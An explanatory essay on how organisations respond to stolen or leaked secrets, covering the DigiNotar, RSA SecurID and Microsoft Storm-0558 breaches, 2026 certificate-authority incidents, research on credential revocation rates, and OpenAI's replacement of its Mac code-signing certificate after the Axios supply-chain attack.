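DigiNotar's daily check of the certificates it had issued against its office records had stopped working. When the check resumed on 19 July, it revealed certificates that nobody had ordered, and staff revoked them the same day. They found more on 20 and 27 July and revoked those too. They shut down the certificate servers on the night of 21 July and called in an outside security firm, which confirmed that an intruder had compromised one of them. On 28 July they learned that someone in Iran had checked whether a false certificate was still valid. By the end of the month they believed they had contained the incident.

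They had told neither their customers nor the Dutch authorities, a failure that the EU's cybersecurity agency criticised in ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*.

DigiNotar had no good reason to be confident that its search had found every false certificate. The intruder had full control of the servers, which also stored their own logs, and Fox-IT found that someone had tampered with the logs. A suspicious entry could therefore reveal a false certificate, but other false certificates might not appear in the logs at all.

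One of the certificates it missed was valid for any address ending in google.com. To use it, an attacker also had to divert people who were trying to reach Google. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker probably did this by sending false answers to the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses. Those servers store answers temporarily, so they would have sent everyone who asked for Google's address to the attacker's machine. The victim's browser accepted the forged certificate and showed a secure connection. The attacker could then carry out a man-in-the-middle attack, either presenting a fake login page to collect passwords or passing the traffic on to Google and reading it on the way.

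Many browsers check with the certificate authority that a certificate is still valid, so the victims' computers contacted DigiNotar. Its logs recorded requests about the false Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. The number of victims is less certain, because several people can share an address and some older browsers did not make this check.

DigiNotar learned of the attack from outsiders. On 28 August a user in Iran reported on a Google support forum that the Chrome browser was blocking Gmail. Chrome applied an extra check to Google's own certificates, and the forged one failed it. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar the next day. DigiNotar then revoked the certificate, 41 days after its staff found the first forgeries.

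DigiNotar hired Fox-IT on 30 August. Two days later, it changed its system to treat every certificate missing from its records as revoked. This worked better than finding forgeries one by one because it also covered those nobody had found. But DigiNotar's software could probably produce a forgery with the same serial number as a genuine certificate, and that forgery would have passed the new test. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out others, and the intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers. Industry standards therefore required DigiNotar to revoke every certificate from the affected authorities.

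The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September and put its own director in charge of the company's operations. Most browser makers that hadn't already rejected DigiNotar's certificates then did. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Replacing its certificates took longer. Its government certificates remained valid until 28 September, and the Dutch tax administration kept using some others after November, with extra precautions.

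If DigiNotar had announced in July that it might not have found everything, it could probably have prevented much of the harm, since the mass attack took place in August and browser makers acted within days once they knew. But the announcement would also have put the certificates of ministries, lawyers and notaries in doubt, and might have ruined the company anyway.

### RSA, 2011

RSA, an American security company, made SecurID tokens, small devices that typically displayed a new six-digit code every minute. An employee logging into a company's network typed in the code and a PIN. Each device calculated its codes from the time and a stored secret number called a seed. The employer's server had a copy of the seed and did the same calculation. Anyone else who had the seed could produce the codes without the device.

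A thief with a collection of stolen seeds would still need to know which one belonged to a particular employee, and the employee's PIN. A fake login page could supply both. Suppose the thief has 40 million seeds and tricks an employee into typing a PIN and a code into the page. There are a million possible six-digit codes, so about 40 of the seeds would produce that code at that moment. A second code, a minute later, would almost certainly narrow these down to one.

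In March 2011, RSA noticed an intruder in its network who had got in by emailing employees a spreadsheet containing hidden malicious code. On 17 March, RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, told customers in an open letter that the intruder had taken information related to SecurID. He said the information would not permit a successful direct attack on customers but could weaken their protection as part of a broader attack. RSA advised customers to require stronger PINs and to guard the records that linked each SecurID device to its user.

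The letter didn't say whether the intruder had the seeds, the secret keys that generated the codes. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government report on the Microsoft case, states that the intruder had stolen them and that tens of millions of people used SecurID at the time.

RSA told the public much sooner than DigiNotar did, and Coviello's statement about a broader attack was accurate. But customers deciding whether to replace their devices mainly needed to know whether someone else could now calculate the codes. If the seeds had been stolen, even customers with stronger PINs would again be relying largely on a password.

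In late May the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin disclosed an attack on its network, but said it had stopped the attack before losing any customer or employee data. On 6 June RSA confirmed that the attackers had used information stolen from RSA in March. It offered new tokens to customers that used them mainly to protect corporate networks and intellectual property. For businesses with many consumers, such as banks, it offered to monitor for suspicious transactions instead. RSA said it had already been speeding up replacements for government agencies and defence companies, but the wider offer came 81 days after Coviello's first letter.

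The seed couldn't be changed remotely, so replacing it meant making a new device and sending it to the user. EMC, which owned RSA, recorded a $66 million charge for the breach that quarter. The expense makes the delay easier to understand, but the delay left customers relying on old tokens that RSA had good reason to distrust.

### Microsoft, 2023

When someone logs into their email, Microsoft's identity system checks the password and issues a login token, a short file that identifies the user and is valid for a limited time. The system signs the token with a signing key, and the mail server then checks the signature, so the user doesn't have to enter the password again. A thief who has the signing key can forge a token for any user, and the mail server will accept it. Changing the victim's password doesn't keep the thief out, because forging a token doesn't require the password.

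In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, read email using a key that Microsoft had made in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board found two reasons such an old key still worked so well.

Microsoft had planned to retire one of its signing keys for consumer accounts in March 2021. It rotated these keys by hand, although it had automated the process for organisations. In 2021 the manual process contributed to a major outage, and Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether. This avoided another outage, but Microsoft went on trusting the same keys indefinitely, and it had no automatic alert to tell staff that a key was getting old.

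The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing the valid keys for consumers and organisations in one place, but it hadn't properly updated the software that was supposed to distinguish the two kinds of key. Its mail service for organisations therefore accepted tokens signed with the stolen consumer key, which gave access to practically any mailbox on the service.

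The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, found the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 its security staff noticed unusual access to its email. The next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule searched a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. It had given false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent. The State Department still investigated and contacted Microsoft that day, whereas the German naval staff had treated such ambiguity as a reason to relax.

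Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected someone's device. On its advice, British investigators spent the first two days of their inquiry collecting victims' devices, which did not help the inquiry. On 26 June Microsoft realised that the intruders were forging tokens, and it treated the case as an emergency. Oddly, the Board says the key was invalidated on 24 June, two days before this discovery, and elsewhere says Microsoft had cleared stored copies by the 27th. By 3 July the company had also fixed the flaw in its mail service and replaced other signing keys.

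Invalidating the key also helped the investigation. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with it, so every token that carried its signature had to be a forgery. This helped the company establish that the intruders had reached 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. They had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft notified a British organisation on 19 June and the US Commerce Department on 23 June, and published its first account on 11 July. It was slower to approach CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, because it wanted to be more certain of the cause. Some victims thought Microsoft's warnings were spam and ignored them. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. He later learned from the FBI that someone had been in his account.

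Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz then showed that the key could have signed tokens for many applications besides email. Microsoft told the Board that its logs showed the intruders had accessed only email. The Board accepted that the intruders had been selective but noted that they could have used the key elsewhere.

On 6 September Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation of how the intruders had got the key. The company wrote that its signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that a snapshot of the system's memory had accidentally included the key. The snapshot had then ended up on the ordinary corporate network, where the intruders could have reached it through an engineer's account they had taken over that year. Microsoft said it had no logs of the theft itself.

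Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had never found a snapshot containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023 but didn't correct its public account until 12 March 2024, 188 days after publishing it and after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found the cause would also think it had fixed it.

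Microsoft's leading theory is still that the key leaked through the engineer's account. But as of the Board's report, nobody had found evidence for this, and nobody could rule out that other keys were stolen too. If the theory is right, the key leaked shortly after the month when Microsoft had planned to retire it.

The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It said every other major cloud provider had worked to redesign its systems after earlier attacks, including the theft from RSA. Google's researchers had linked Storm-0558 to the group behind that theft.

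In September 2024, Microsoft said that hardware security modules now generated, stored and automatically rotated the keys that sign login tokens for both consumers and organisations. In April 2025, it said it had moved the consumer signing service to machines that encrypt their memory while in use, and was moving the service for organisations as well. These changes address both the stalled rotation and the leak Microsoft suspects, though the descriptions are the company's own.

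### Certificate authorities in 2026

In November 2026 DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, disclosed a data breach that apparently involved no keys. According to Greig (2026), in *Certificate authority DigiCert reports data breach involving business customer info*, the company moved a business system in February 2025 and accidentally left it open to the internet. An intruder later read customers' names, contact details and, in some cases, passports and driver's licences. DigiCert said that the intruder could not issue certificates and took no customer login details, and that its certificate services were unaffected.

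DigiCert was still slow to respond, as DigiNotar had been. It noticed unauthorised accounts on the system on 18 June 2026 but dismissed them as harmless, according to The IT Nerd's *DigiCert confirms customer data breach following 16-month security lapse* (2026). Greig writes that DigiCert began to establish from 21 June that outsiders could reach the system, but the intruder started reading the database on 27 June and the company closed the gap only by 2 July. It confirmed the theft on 19 October. A spokesperson said there was no evidence of misuse, but anyone misusing a copied passport would probably do so outside the systems DigiCert can monitor.

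An earlier breach at DigiCert did produce fraudulent certificates, though again the company's own signing keys were not stolen. In April an attacker contacted its customer support by chat and sent a file that looked like a screenshot but contained malicious software. According to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026), the attacker then used the infected support machines to read the codes that customers use to collect certificates they have ordered. Anyone with a code could collect the certificate, and criminals used some of these certificates to sign password-stealing software.

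DigiCert found one infected machine within a day but missed another for almost two weeks because the security software on it wasn't working properly. A researcher who reported the misuse helped the company find the second machine, and DigiCert called itself "lucky". It revoked 60 certificates, 27 because it had tied them to the attacker and 33 because it couldn't confirm that the right customers controlled them. DigiNotar had revoked only the certificates it knew to be false.

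Another certificate authority, eMudhra of India, did expose its private keys in 2026. In April 2025 it had generated 16 key pairs and moved them between security modules from different manufacturers with a script its engineers had written. Mahadik (2026), in *eMudhra security incident*, reports that a bug in the script cut eight of the private keys down to a single byte. A proper key of this kind is a number of about 116 digits, but these eight ranged from 4 to 237. A fixed calculation turns a private key into its public key, so anyone could calculate the public key for every number below 256 and see which ones matched those in eMudhra's certificates.

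The certificates for these keys were public for about 18 months and passed two rounds of audits, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*. An outside researcher using the name Wayne worked out the private keys and proved it by signing a message with all eight. Browser makers blocked the affected certificates without waiting for eMudhra to investigate. Firefox and Chrome did so on 17 October, the day Mozilla received the report. Apple followed on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, according to the Czech news site Root.cz's *Certifikační autoritě eMudhra unikly klíče, prohlížeče urychleně revokují*.

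Google's Chrome team said it had found no forged certificates in the public logs. This is better evidence than DigiNotar had, because modern browsers accept a website's certificate only with proof that it was published in such a log. They would reject a forged certificate that had been kept secret. But the evidence doesn't cover every use of the keys, since two of the eight were for signing programs and some software doesn't check the logs.

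eMudhra's own first assessment was too optimistic. On 19 October it said that the other eight keys were unaffected, because its script had handled them differently. On 7 November it revoked those as well, since it could no longer show that it had handled them according to its rules. Their secret parts had been in the ordinary memory of a computer during the move. Microsoft decided to remove all of eMudhra's remaining root certificates from its products, and eMudhra is giving up its global certificate business.

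### How long the stolen secrets worked

The exposure windows of DigiNotar, RSA and Microsoft are hard to measure in the same way. DigiNotar lost control of its keys only briefly, but the certificates the intruder signed stayed valid after the intruder was gone. RSA's window closed at a different time for each customer, depending on when new tokens arrived. Microsoft quickly ended the known misuse after the State Department called, but it doesn't know when the key was stolen. In the table, each window starts at the first known or likely use of the secret.

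| | DigiNotar | RSA | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder could use the secret | From 10 July 2011 | From about March 2011 | From 15 May 2023 at the latest, perhaps from 2021 |
| First sign | 19 July, from its own routine check | March, from its own staff | 15 June, from the State Department |
| First public statement | After a user's post on 28 August | 17 March | 11 July |
| Secret stopped working | About 3 September, when most browsers had rejected DigiNotar | When each customer replaced its tokens; wider offer on 6 June | About 24 June |
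| Exposure window | About 55 days | More than 81 days for customers who waited for the wider offer | At least 40 days, perhaps two years |
| Time from first sign to the end | About 46 days | More than 81 days for the same customers | About 9 days |
| What revealed the wider problem | A Gmail user's warning | The attack on Lockheed Martin | Wiz's research |

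## How often are leaked secrets actually replaced?

We know how long DigiNotar, RSA and Microsoft took to replace their stolen secrets because their breaches were so serious. Most organisations that leak a secret never appear in an official report, so to find out what they do, researchers have to collect leaked secrets in bulk and check weeks or years later whether they still work.

Researchers have measured how often leaked secrets are replaced several times since 2008. Three of the studies below checked within about a month of a warning, and each found that owners had replaced about a quarter of the exposed secrets at most.

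### Keys on public web pages

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched pages collected from about ten million websites in September 2025 for credentials to 14 online services. These included AWS (Amazon's cloud computing service), OpenAI, Stripe (payments) and Telegram (messaging). Part of a website's code runs in the visitor's browser, so anyone who opens the page can read any credentials in that code. Many of the credentials got there when the software that packs a site's code for publication copied in settings that should have stayed on the company's server.

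A string that looks like a key may be something else, or a key that its owner has already revoked. The researchers therefore sent each candidate to the service with a harmless request, such as asking AWS which account it belonged to, and counted it only if the service accepted it. Of about two million candidates, 1,748 were working credentials. These had been public for 12 months on average, and some for 60 months, the furthest back the researchers looked.

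The 119 credentials for GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private. One set of AWS credentials belonged to a bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

The researchers emailed the owners, asked them to remove the credential and revoke it, and sent a reminder a week later. They checked whether each credential was still on a page and whether it still worked, daily for two weeks and once more after about six months.

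| Credentials | Before the emails | Day 14 | Day 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still on a web page | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Still working | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

Within two weeks, half of the exposed credentials had disappeared from the web, but only about 26 per cent had stopped working. By day 172, 44 per cent had stopped working, so more than half still worked almost six months after the warning. The two rows start from different totals, probably because some services blocked the researchers' checks.

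The number of credentials on public pages rose again after day 14. Demir and colleagues think developers republished them by accident. This is plausible, because a key that a developer deletes from the finished page but not from the settings it came from will reappear in the next version of the site. The count would also have risen if the researchers' software had failed to load some pages on day 14. A key that reappears is as dangerous as before unless its owner has revoked it.

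The study had no comparison group of owners who were not notified. When owners received no warning, about 10 per cent of credentials disappeared from public pages in the first month after exposure, so the emails probably caused most of the removals. There is no similar baseline for revocation, so some of the 26 per cent might have been revoked anyway.

A credential removed from a web page may survive in an archived copy, and strangers do try to use credentials they find. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) describes an experiment with decoy cloud storage that anyone could open. Visitors downloaded and deleted files and uploaded malicious programs. In eight cases, they followed the login instructions in a decoy file exactly and tried to log in to the server it described.

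### Differences between services and countries

The owners' response depended heavily on the service. After two weeks, 122 of the AWS keys (55 per cent) no longer worked. The researchers recorded one revocation among the 186 working Telegram credentials they had found, and one for Bitly, which shortens web addresses.

The number of OpenAI keys on web pages fell fastest, from 153 to 44 (71 per cent). Websites removed 62 per cent of Stripe credentials and 57 per cent of GitHub credentials, but only 20 per cent of Bitly credentials. These figures are a poor measure of how many keys stopped working, because many websites removed credentials without revoking them, particularly those for OpenAI, GitHub and Telegram.

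Demir and colleagues also ranked countries, assigning websites to them using Google's data on the sites Chrome users visit. Italian websites revoked leaked credentials most often, followed by Indian and Japanese ones. South Korean websites removed them most often, at more than 60 per cent, followed by those in Brazil, Russia and Taiwan. Yet Russia and Taiwan, along with Ukraine, had the lowest revocation rates. The rankings don't account for the type of credential leaked, so a country whose websites mostly leaked Telegram credentials would rank low on revocation whatever its developers' habits.

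Owners' replies did not reliably indicate what action they took. The global bank acknowledged the warning and promptly removed its credentials from the web. A national energy provider and a supplier to one country's main banks revoked theirs without ever replying.

Some owners publish credentials on purpose, so a credential that still works is not always a failure. One company explained that its AWS key could only add data to a single stream, so the worst a stranger could do was send junk and run up costs. But owners sometimes misjudge what a key allows. A developer whose software goes into radio transmitters for drones and toys said at first that his exposed key could only read public code. He then checked, found that it gave full access to his code, and revoked it.

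### Earlier studies of storage, containers and developers

In *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025) looked for secrets in cloud storage that its owners had left open to the internet. Using an index dated January 2024, they downloaded about nine million files of types programmers use for settings and scripts, and found 215 working secrets. They reported 160 to the owners and the rest to the storage companies. The owners fixed 95, or 59 per cent of the 160 reported to them.

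This figure looks much better than the 26 per cent in *Keys on Doormats*, but the two don't measure quite the same thing. El Yadmani and colleagues note that some owners only closed the storage and left the secret valid. El Yadmani's team also had help from CSIRT.global, a Dutch volunteer organisation experienced in tracking down the owners of exposed data, while Demir and colleagues mostly wrote to standard addresses such as security@ and info@.

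*Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) shows what can happen when nobody warns the people at risk. It examined more than 337,000 container images, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. Once a developer publishes an image, anyone can download it and start a copy. About 8.5 per cent of the images contained secrets, including 52,107 private keys. Often no one had put the key there deliberately. When a developer installs the remote-login program OpenSSH while building an image, the installer generates a new private key. On an ordinary computer this gives each machine its own key, but every copy of an image gets the same one, and anyone who downloads the image can read it.

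The researchers then searched 15 months of internet scans for computers that relied on these keys to prove their identity. The number of such computers rose 13 per cent, from 243,419 at the start to 275,269 in October 2022, and the number of leaked keys in use rose from 535 to 740. Everyone who used a popular image received the key it contained, so a few hundred keys could affect hundreds of thousands of computers. New use of leaked keys outpaced any replacement, but the figures don't show how many owners replaced a key, since some may have done so while others started new copies. Most of the people running these computers had probably not leaked anything and didn't know that their keys were public.

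The other early study, *Pushed by Accident* (Krause, Klemmer and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 109 developers in the autumn of 2021, 33 of whom had experienced a leak. When asked what they had done about a leak, had seen others do or would do themselves, 59 developers mentioned revoking or renewing the secret. In June and July 2022, the researchers interviewed 14 developers who had experienced a leak. Ten had revoked or changed the secret, and three had done neither.

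Fourteen volunteers are too few for a reliable rate, and people who agree to discuss their mistakes with researchers may have handled them better than average. Even so, only slightly more than half of the survey's respondents thought of replacing the secret, the one remedy that makes a leaked secret useless. Several interviewees also misunderstood Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to their code. Git stores earlier versions, so a password deleted from the current version of a file can still be found in the file's history.

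### Debian in 2008 and Heartbleed in 2014

Leaks happen one at a time and often in private, so it is usually hard to tell when an owner should have acted. Two software flaws were exceptions, because they exposed keys all over the internet and became public on a known day.

The first affected Debian, a free operating system that runs many web servers. OpenSSL keys normally have far more possible values than Enigma had settings, but in 2006 a change to Debian's version of OpenSSL accidentally removed almost all the randomness used to make them. The remaining randomness came mainly from a number, at most 32,768, that the operating system assigns to each running program. An attacker could therefore generate every possible key for a given type of computer and key length in advance, then look up the private key that matched a server's public one.

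Debian announced the flaw and released a fix in May 2008. The fix did not replace existing keys, so owners of weak keys also had to generate new ones and get new certificates for them. Yilek and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys Are Public*, scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily, starting four days after the announcement. Of the 751 servers they found with weak keys, 30 per cent were still using them almost six months later.

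Yilek and colleagues found that owners were still replacing weak keys six months after the flaw was announced. They saw no early rush like the one that follows an ordinary software flaw, when many owners install the fix in the first days and the rest follow slowly. Certificate authorities also kept issuing certificates for weak keys long after the flaw became public, although they could have checked each request against a list of the possible keys.

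Weak Debian keys were certainly unsafe, but owners had more trouble judging whether Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, had exposed their keys, because an attack normally left no trace. The prudent response was to patch OpenSSL, create a new key, get a new certificate and revoke the old one.

*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang et al., 2014) tracked the certificates of the million most popular websites. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, more than 73 per cent of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced, and more than 87 per cent had not been revoked. Revocations, which somebody had to be at work to request, also dropped sharply at weekends, even in the first days after the announcement.

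Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, found that only about 10 per cent of the sites they identified as vulnerable replaced their certificates within a month. The figure may be low partly because their scans began about two days after the announcement, when the most alert owners had already patched their software, so their sites no longer appeared vulnerable.

Of the sites that replaced their certificates, 14 per cent used the same private key again. The new certificate gave these sites no added protection. A website sends its certificate to every visitor, so a thief who had the old private key could copy the new certificate and use the two together.

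### What the security companies count

*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report by the company GitGuardian, has the longest record of what happens to leaked credentials. Of the credentials that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70 per cent still worked in January 2025 and more than 64 per cent still worked in January 2026. Fewer than a tenth of those that still worked in January 2025 stopped working over the next year. It seems that owners who don't replace a leaked credential early on probably won't replace it later.

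The number of leaks is also growing. GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in code published on GitHub in 2025, up 34 per cent from the year before. In 2021 the count was about 11 million. Leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81 per cent, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026). GitGuardian's total counts detections, which may not be working credentials, as the two million candidates in *Keys on Doormats* show. But a count of confirmed secrets leaves many out, because about 46 per cent of critical secrets belong to services that offer no way to test them, according to GitGuardian.

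In its *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, the security company Wiz surveyed the private companies on Forbes magazine's AI 50 list of leading AI start-ups. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) says 65 per cent of the companies on the list had leaked secrets, while SecurityWeek more carefully applies that figure only to those with a presence on GitHub. Some of the secrets could have exposed private models or training data. Wiz praised ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, and LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, for responding quickly, but nearly half of its warnings either didn't reach the company or got no reply.

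The 65 per cent counts companies that leaked something, whether or not they fixed it afterwards. GitGuardian and Wiz sell products that detect leaked secrets, so they benefit when the problem looks large. The academic researchers had no such product to sell and also found many secrets that nobody had replaced, which makes GitGuardian's 64 per cent easier to believe.

### Why some secrets are replaced and others aren't

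Leaked secrets are replaced fastest when the owner doesn't have to act. GitHub automatically searches public code for credentials in known formats and reports them to the companies that issued them. Some of these companies check whether a credential is still valid and, if so, revoke it themselves, which leaves it usable for very little time after the leak. Two of the 14 developers in *Pushed by Accident* had credentials revoked this way.

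This may help explain the results for AWS, which Demir and colleagues had alerted along with some other large providers and the websites. More AWS keys stopped working (122) than disappeared from web pages (109), so some probably stopped working while they were still visible. Amazon may have disabled some of them, but the figures don't show who did.

Automatic revocation works only if someone finds the secret and an issuer can revoke it. Many private keys have no issuer, because their owners generate them on their own computers. Krause and colleagues point out that GitHub could at most warn the owner of such a key. A search of the developers' stored code would have missed many of the credentials in *Keys on Doormats*, because they appeared only in the finished web page.

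When the owner has to act, someone must first reach them. Of the 9,746 emails that Demir and colleagues sent, 58 per cent bounced. They reached 71 per cent of the sites they tried to notify after looking up further addresses by hand for banks, hospitals and government bodies. Even a warning that arrives may go unread. Three of the developers interviewed for *Pushed by Accident* discovered their leak only weeks after GitHub had notified them.

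The best evidence that warnings work comes from an experiment on Heartbleed covering about 150,000 computers. Durumeric and colleagues warned some owners before others, and those who had been warned patched the flaw at a rate nearly 50 per cent higher than those who had not. The experiment measured only patching, which is easier than replacing a key.

Sometimes the person warned about a leaked credential can't revoke it. *Keys on Doormats* describes one credential in a script from likr.tw that thousands of websites had included. Those websites could stop using the script, but only the credential's owner could revoke the credential.

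The remaining obstacle to replacing a secret is finding every place it is used. A developer who only deletes a key from a web page, which takes a single edit, can skip that work. Demir and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation: websites ranked between 50,000th and 500,000th in the world revoked their credentials more often than the most or least popular sites. They suggest that the biggest sites use one credential in many systems, while the smallest lack the staff or skill to replace theirs. Both suggestions are guesses, and some owners left a key active for other reasons, such as believing that removing it from the page was enough.

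Some leaked secrets expire before their owners do anything about them. Of the certificates that Dahlmanns and colleagues found in container images, 631 came from public certificate authorities and were valid when added to the image. When the researchers downloaded the images, 141 of these were still valid. The private keys with no expiry date stayed usable as long as any computer accepted them.

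## What did OpenAI do when its signing keys were exposed?

In April 2026 OpenAI replaced a signing key that it thought nobody had stolen, whereas many of the owners in these studies kept using a secret after someone told them it was public. A month later, malware got into the repositories where OpenAI kept its signing keys, and the company had to replace the keys again.

OpenAI's own notices supply most of the facts about both incidents, and outsiders can't check all of them.

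### A malicious library in the signing process

Axios is a library of ready-made code that programmers use to send requests over the web, and developers download it more than 100 million times a week. In late March 2026, attackers took over the account of one of its lead maintainers and published two malicious versions, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. Each installed a hidden program that let the attackers control the computer remotely. The versions were available for only a few hours. Security experts attributed the attack to a North Korean group known mainly for stealing cryptocurrency.

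On 31 March, the automated process that signs OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran one of these versions. The process had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and the web browser Atlas, as OpenAI explained on 10 April in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). (Developers often say "certificate" to mean a certificate together with its private key.) The process also had the credentials that OpenAI used to submit its apps to Apple for checking.

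OpenAI blamed two mistakes in its settings. The process identified a piece of code by a label that can later point to different code, instead of by its exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages. Even a one-day minimum would have made it ignore a malicious version that other people found and removed within hours.

OpenAI concluded, mostly because of timing, that the attackers had probably not taken the key. An automated signing process runs in steps, and the key isn't available until one of them loads it. If the malicious program finished searching before then, it would not have found the key. OpenAI didn't publish the sequence of events, so outsiders can't judge how strong this argument is.

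OpenAI decided to treat the key as compromised even though it thought a compromise unlikely. The German naval staff made the same judgment about Enigma in 1941 and went on trusting it.

### How a Mac checks an app

OpenAI replaced the key quickly but left the old one valid for weeks because of how an app gets from the developer to the user.

1. OpenAI signs the finished app with its private key and attaches a certificate in which Apple confirms that the key belongs to OpenAI.
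2. It sends the signed app to Apple for *notarization*, which Security.NL's *OpenAI getroffen door Axios-aanval, vervangt code signing certificaat* describes as an automated check for malware. If the app passes, Apple issues a "ticket" for that exact version.
3. When a user first opens the downloaded app, the Mac checks the signature, the certificate and the ticket. If the ticket is missing, the Mac refuses to open the app unless the user deliberately overrides the block.

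A thief who has only the signing key can sign malware but can't get it notarized. TechRadar's *OpenAI flags third-party data issue* therefore overstates the risk to Macs from such a thief when it warns that malware signed with a valid certificate is almost guaranteed to get past a computer's protections.

Revocation works differently. Once the certificate is invalid, Macs reject the apps signed with it, including OpenAI's own older versions.

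### Blocking new apps first and revoking later

OpenAI therefore dealt with notarization first. By 10 April it had stopped any new notarization under the old certificate, so a fake ChatGPT app signed with the stolen key would have no notarization ticket. This did not disrupt ordinary users, because the apps they already had kept their tickets and OpenAI could notarize new versions under its new certificate.

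Revoking the old certificate would have disrupted everyone who hadn't yet updated, so OpenAI scheduled the revocation for 8 May, four weeks after its notice, and said the delay would let people update from within the app. Updating that way is also safer, because the app gets the new version directly from OpenAI, while someone whose app has stopped working has to look for a new copy and may find a fake one. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any sign of misuse.

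The exposure lasted 38 days, from 31 March to 8 May, but the danger was greater before OpenAI blocked notarization. Until then, a thief with both the key and the Apple credentials could have submitted a fake app, which might have passed an automated check. OpenAI reviewed every notarization under the old certificate and found only those it expected. This finding is stronger than most "no evidence" statements, because a thief can't get an app notarized without submitting it to Apple. But the review would not have detected an app that a thief signed on their own computer and never submitted.

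For the remaining four weeks, the main risk was that someone would persuade users to override the Mac's block. OpenAI also hired an outside forensics firm and confirmed that nobody had altered its published software.

### When to replace a key without proof

An owner who can't find out whether a key has been stolen can still compare the cost of replacing it with the cost of keeping it. Replacement costs an amount *C* whether or not a thief has the key. Keeping the key costs nothing if no thief has it, but leads to a loss *L* if a thief has it and misuses it. If *p* is the probability that the key is compromised, keeping it costs *p* × *L* on average. Replacing it is therefore cheaper when

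*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose that replacing a key costs $1 million and its misuse would cost $50 million. The owner should replace the key if they think the chance that someone has stolen it is above 2 per cent, which is 1 divided by 50. Keeping the key costs $2.5 million on average if that chance is 5 per cent, but only $500,000 if it is 1 per cent, which is less than the price of replacing it.

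These figures are invented, and OpenAI published none. But they show why the company could replace the key without contradicting its statement that the key had probably not been stolen. "Probably not" could mean a 5 or a 40 per cent chance of theft, and both are well above 2 per cent.

The rule simplifies most real cases by assuming that anyone who steals the key will misuse it and that replacing the key prevents the whole loss. If only half of thieves would use the key, the threshold doubles to 4 per cent. The threshold also depends on whose losses the owner counts. A fake ChatGPT app would mostly harm the people who installed it. If they would bear $40 million of the loss and the company counts only its own $10 million, its threshold rises to 10 per cent.

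The same reasoning applies to when to revoke the old certificate. Suppose that blocking notarization prevents nine-tenths of the possible loss, leaving $5 million at risk, and that revoking the certificate immediately would cost an extra $800,000 because many users haven't updated yet. Immediate revocation is worthwhile only if the chance of theft is above 16 per cent (0.8 divided by 5). An owner who puts the chance at 5 per cent should replace the key now and revoke the old certificate later, as OpenAI did. If signs of misuse then appeared, theft would be nearly certain and the owner should revoke the certificate immediately.

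### What revocation did to users

On 8 May, Macs began to treat old copies of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas apps as malware, according to heise online's *Alleged malware*. Users saw a message that the app "was not opened because it contains malware", and the Mac moved the app to the trash. Heise online's editors saw this happen to their own copy of Atlas. Some warnings appeared after a restart, before the user had tried to open anything.

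OpenAI had warned that older versions might stop working, but it described this mainly as a block on new downloads and first-time launches. People also lost apps they had already been using. In *macos deleted my chatgpt Atlas*, a post on Apple's support forum, Matiello11 (2026) reports losing Atlas after having it installed for months. The Mac also blocked a new installer downloaded from OpenAI's website. The post doesn't explain why, and it is only one person's report.

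OpenAI had told users about the deadline through its apps, according to AppleInsider's *If your Mac is saying the ChatGPT app is malware*. People who rarely opened the apps were likely to miss the message and were the least likely to have updated. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the original poster suspected a feud between Apple and OpenAI. An Apple support engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice.

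The warning was wrong about these copies, which contained no malware. False alarms like this may make people readier to ignore a real warning, and OpenAI's protection against fake apps depended on people not pressing the Mac's "Open Anyway" button. One person who replied to Matiello11 mentioned that the Mac might offer this button, but said to use it only with an installer from OpenAI's official site.

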